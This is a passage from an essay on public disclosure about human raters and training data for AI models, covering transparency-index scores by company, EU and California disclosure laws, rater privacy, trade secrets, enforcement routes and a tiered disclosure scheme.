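Still, some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named its computing power supplier in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data, which is a more serious loss for anyone trying to interpret human judgements.

Twelve items cover how developers acquire training data. Three concern new human-generated data: its main sources, the instructions people received, and their pay, location and protections. Two concern the sources and purpose of synthetic data. The paper by Wan and colleagues gives one combined score for the twelve, but that score limits how many of these five items each company can have met.

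| Company | Data acquisition items met, out of 12 | Items met on human-generated and synthetic data, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 5 |
| Writer | 7 | 1 to 5 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each | 4 at most |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 at most |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 2 at most |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 at most |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data. That was the one item AI21 Labs missed, so AI21 Labs must have met all five. OpenAI published a lot about its raters for InstructGPT in 2022, but it can have met at most one of the five for o3.

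A company that scores five out of five may still disclose much less than a pollster would. The items don't cover how a developer selected and tested its raters, how many dropped out, or how much of the work the busiest ones did. They also cover data for building models, but not the people who judge a finished one. The first edition had a question about wages for data labour, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The 2025 edition combines pay, location and protections in one item, so a company's score doesn't show which of the three was missing.

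A point doesn't always mean that readers learned the underlying fact. For some items, a developer can earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. This is sensible and similar to AAPOR's rule on unknown facts, but a high score could include several points earned this way.

### What the law leaves out

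The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. Developers could be penalized from 2 August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The template sorts content by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, users' data and synthetic data.

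A developer could complete the template without saying how it recruited, paid or checked its raters, what instructions it gave them or how many judgements it threw away. The summary doesn't cover data used only to test a model. Wan and colleagues expect the law to raise scores in later editions of their index, partly because they matched their data items to the template's categories, but those scores could rise without the public learning much more about raters.

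California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains personal information. Developers must also say whether they used synthetic data. The law defines training to include testing and fine-tuning, so it covers more of evaluation than the EU summary does.

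For labelled datasets, California requires a description of the types of label. A developer could write only "contractors' preferences between pairs of answers, 2025". The reader would know that preference data existed but not whether it came from 20 people or 20,000. Neither law requires developers to disclose what share of the judgements an AI model produced.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

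Disclosure takes time, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Participating companies had four weeks to answer the 100 items, with up to two more weeks on request. A form about raters would be much shorter, and most of the answers should already be in invoices, project plans and software logs. Reconstructing facts that nobody recorded at the time would take the most work.

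Small producers have the best case for lighter rules. If the form took 20 hours at $75 an hour, it would add $1,500 to the cost of a dataset. That is 15% of a $10,000 project but only 0.15% of a $1 million one. Small projects could use a shorter form and write "not recorded" where necessary. The standard should also change rarely. A company that built its records around the 2024 index would have found more than half of the items new a year later.

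Privacy is a harder problem, and a paper can expose its raters by describing them, even if it releases no data about them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce, as an example of thorough reporting, a passage by Haber and others (2023) about 14 people who labelled online attacks. The passage gives their nationalities, languages, genders and age bands, and mentions that one identified as Minang and one as Javanese, so a colleague might easily recognise them.

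Raters can be identifiable even in a larger group. Suppose a dataset links each judgement to the rater's gender (two categories), age (five), education (four), politics (three) and ethnicity (six). These traits have 720 possible combinations, so in a country with 700 raters, many would be the only rater with their combination. Publishing separate totals for each trait is much safer than publishing a profile for each rater, but it prevents others from studying how the traits combine.

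A producer can reduce the risk by collecting less personal data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting traits such as age and political orientation for subjective tasks, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe. Only 15 of the 2,667 tasks reported political orientation. This is a gap for tasks that involve judging political bias, but political orientation hardly matters for tasks such as marking the verbs in a sentence.

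Companies most often defend secrecy by appealing to competition. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 items. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that disclosures about training data would help someone poison it by planting harmful examples. This risk also applies to human judgements, because an attacker could sign up as a rater if a company announced which platform it was hiring on.

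Publishing after data collection has finished would remove most of that risk. The competitive argument is also stronger for some items than for others. Detailed instructions may reveal what a company wants its next model to do, but a rival would probably gain little from knowing that 12% of raters dropped out. IBM received full marks on data acquisition, so a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. But IBM mainly sells to businesses, which may value openness more than ChatGPT's users do, so its example doesn't prove that OpenAI could disclose as much without harming its business.

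### False statements and box-ticking

A producer could lie, or unknowingly repeat a vendor's lie. The audit of research papers and the index might not detect either, since both measure what people disclose, not whether it's true.

Specific statements are easier to disprove than vague ones. Anyone with the data and rater codes can check a producer's claim that no rater made more than 250 judgements, but they can't check "we used a diverse group of experienced annotators." For facts that the data can't confirm, such as pay, the producer could keep invoices and contracts for a fixed period and let an auditor examine a sample. This wouldn't stop a determined fraudster, but it would make lying riskier than leaving the information out.

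Disclosures that follow the rules but say nothing useful are more common than false ones and probably do more damage. Earlier editions of the index gave a point for describing a model's capabilities, but Wan and colleagues came to think that answers as broad as "text generation" were worthless. They tightened the wording and supplied examples of good answers. Companies' answers became more specific and easier to compare, though almost all of IBM's copied the format of the examples.

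Copying a format does no harm if the blanks are filled with real numbers. A dull sentence such as "We recruited [number] raters through [platform] and removed [number] for [reason]" is more useful than a page about a company's commitment to quality.

### Who could enforce a standard

| Means | Whom it reaches | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Researchers who want to publish | Reject or delay a paper | Companies can publish on their own websites |
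| Membership schemes | Organisations that choose to join | Review reports and expel members | The most secretive can stay out |
| Buyers' contracts | Vendors and developers who want the sale | Withhold payment | The public may never see the answers |
| Auditors | Companies that let them in | Check records and interview raters | Access often depends on consent |
| Regulators | Companies in their market | Demand information and impose fines | The law may not cover raters |

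Journals and conferences could start soonest because they already check papers before publication. The evidence that the 2022 checklist helped is weak, which suggests that they should check the answers as well as ask the questions. Software could do some of this checking cheaply. Extracting the data for the large audit cost Kunilovskaya and colleagues €8,300, or about €4 for each of the 1,995 papers. The model they used made too many mistakes to be a basis for rejecting papers, but it could flag a missing pay rate or rater count for an editor to check.

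The index offers some evidence that asking companies directly helps. After receiving their draft scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of about 19 items each, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points on average. Some of those changes corrected the researchers' mistakes rather than disclosing anything new. Still, producers might disclose more if a membership scheme helped them complete a form, as AAPOR's reviewers do for pollsters, than if they were given only a checklist.

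Companies that don't take part are a bigger problem for AI than for polling because a few developers account for so much of the market. Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted don't appear in the index, including Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which all declined. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

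Business customers may be able to get developers to disclose more. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses met, on average, about five times as many items on data, computing and other inputs as the rest did. The sample is tiny, and Amazon scored far lower than the other three. Still, a hospital or bank that buys a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask who judged the answers. Unlike a person with a $20 subscription, it could require full disclosure in its contract, and the developer could then require the same of its vendors.

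Auditors can learn things that no form would reveal, but the work is slow. Fairwork (2025) assessed working conditions at the vendor Appen's site in Imus, Philippines, between September 2024 and October 2025, using a company-wide survey, 14 long interviews and evidence from managers. Appen scored 4 out of 10. Auditing every dataset this way is impractical, so auditors would probably have to pick a few at random each year.

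Audits can also change what a vendor does. Sama invited Fairwork to examine its East African operations in 2023 and at first received no points. According to Fairwork (2025), the company then supplied more evidence, made 24 changes to its policies and practices, and reached 5 out of 10 that year. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better documentation rather than better practices. When Fairwork assessed HITL, it could reach subcontractors because HITL put the researchers in touch with them. A vendor with more to hide could refuse to help unless its client's contract required it to cooperate.

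Of the groups listed, only regulators can compel disclosure from a company that needs neither a publication nor a particular customer. They could add a few questions about raters to the existing training-data summaries more easily than they could write a new law, but a legal form would be hard to change quickly if it turned out to have loopholes. Voluntary commitments are weaker. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full, yet met none of the index's items on data acquisition. The code mostly covers what companies tell regulators, so signing it didn't oblige Mistral to disclose this information to the public.

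### Public, on request or confidential

A standard for AI data could keep AAPOR's split between public facts and those available on request, and add a confidential tier for facts that could endanger raters or expose a company's plans. The same subject can appear in more than one tier:

| Subject | Public | On request | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' backgrounds | Totals in broad groups | Detailed records, for researchers who agree to protect them | Names and identity documents |
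| Vendors | Type of vendor and countries where raters worked | Names, once the project is over | Contracts and invoices |
| Instructions | Definition of a good answer | Full guidelines and training material | Test questions still in use |
| Quality checks | Rules and number of raters removed | Results for each batch | Methods of detecting fraud |

Companies would be tempted to put everything in the more restricted tiers. To discourage this, a standard could require a reason for each fact withheld from the public and a date for reconsidering the decision. The producer should also publish a list of what it holds in those two tiers, because people can't request a record they don't know exists.

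The middle tier needs a deadline for responses and somebody to handle complaints, or requests for material listed as "available on request" will often go unanswered. An auditor or regulator could read the material in the confidential tier and publish a short statement such as "The invoices show that raters in Kenya received between $4 and $6 an hour."
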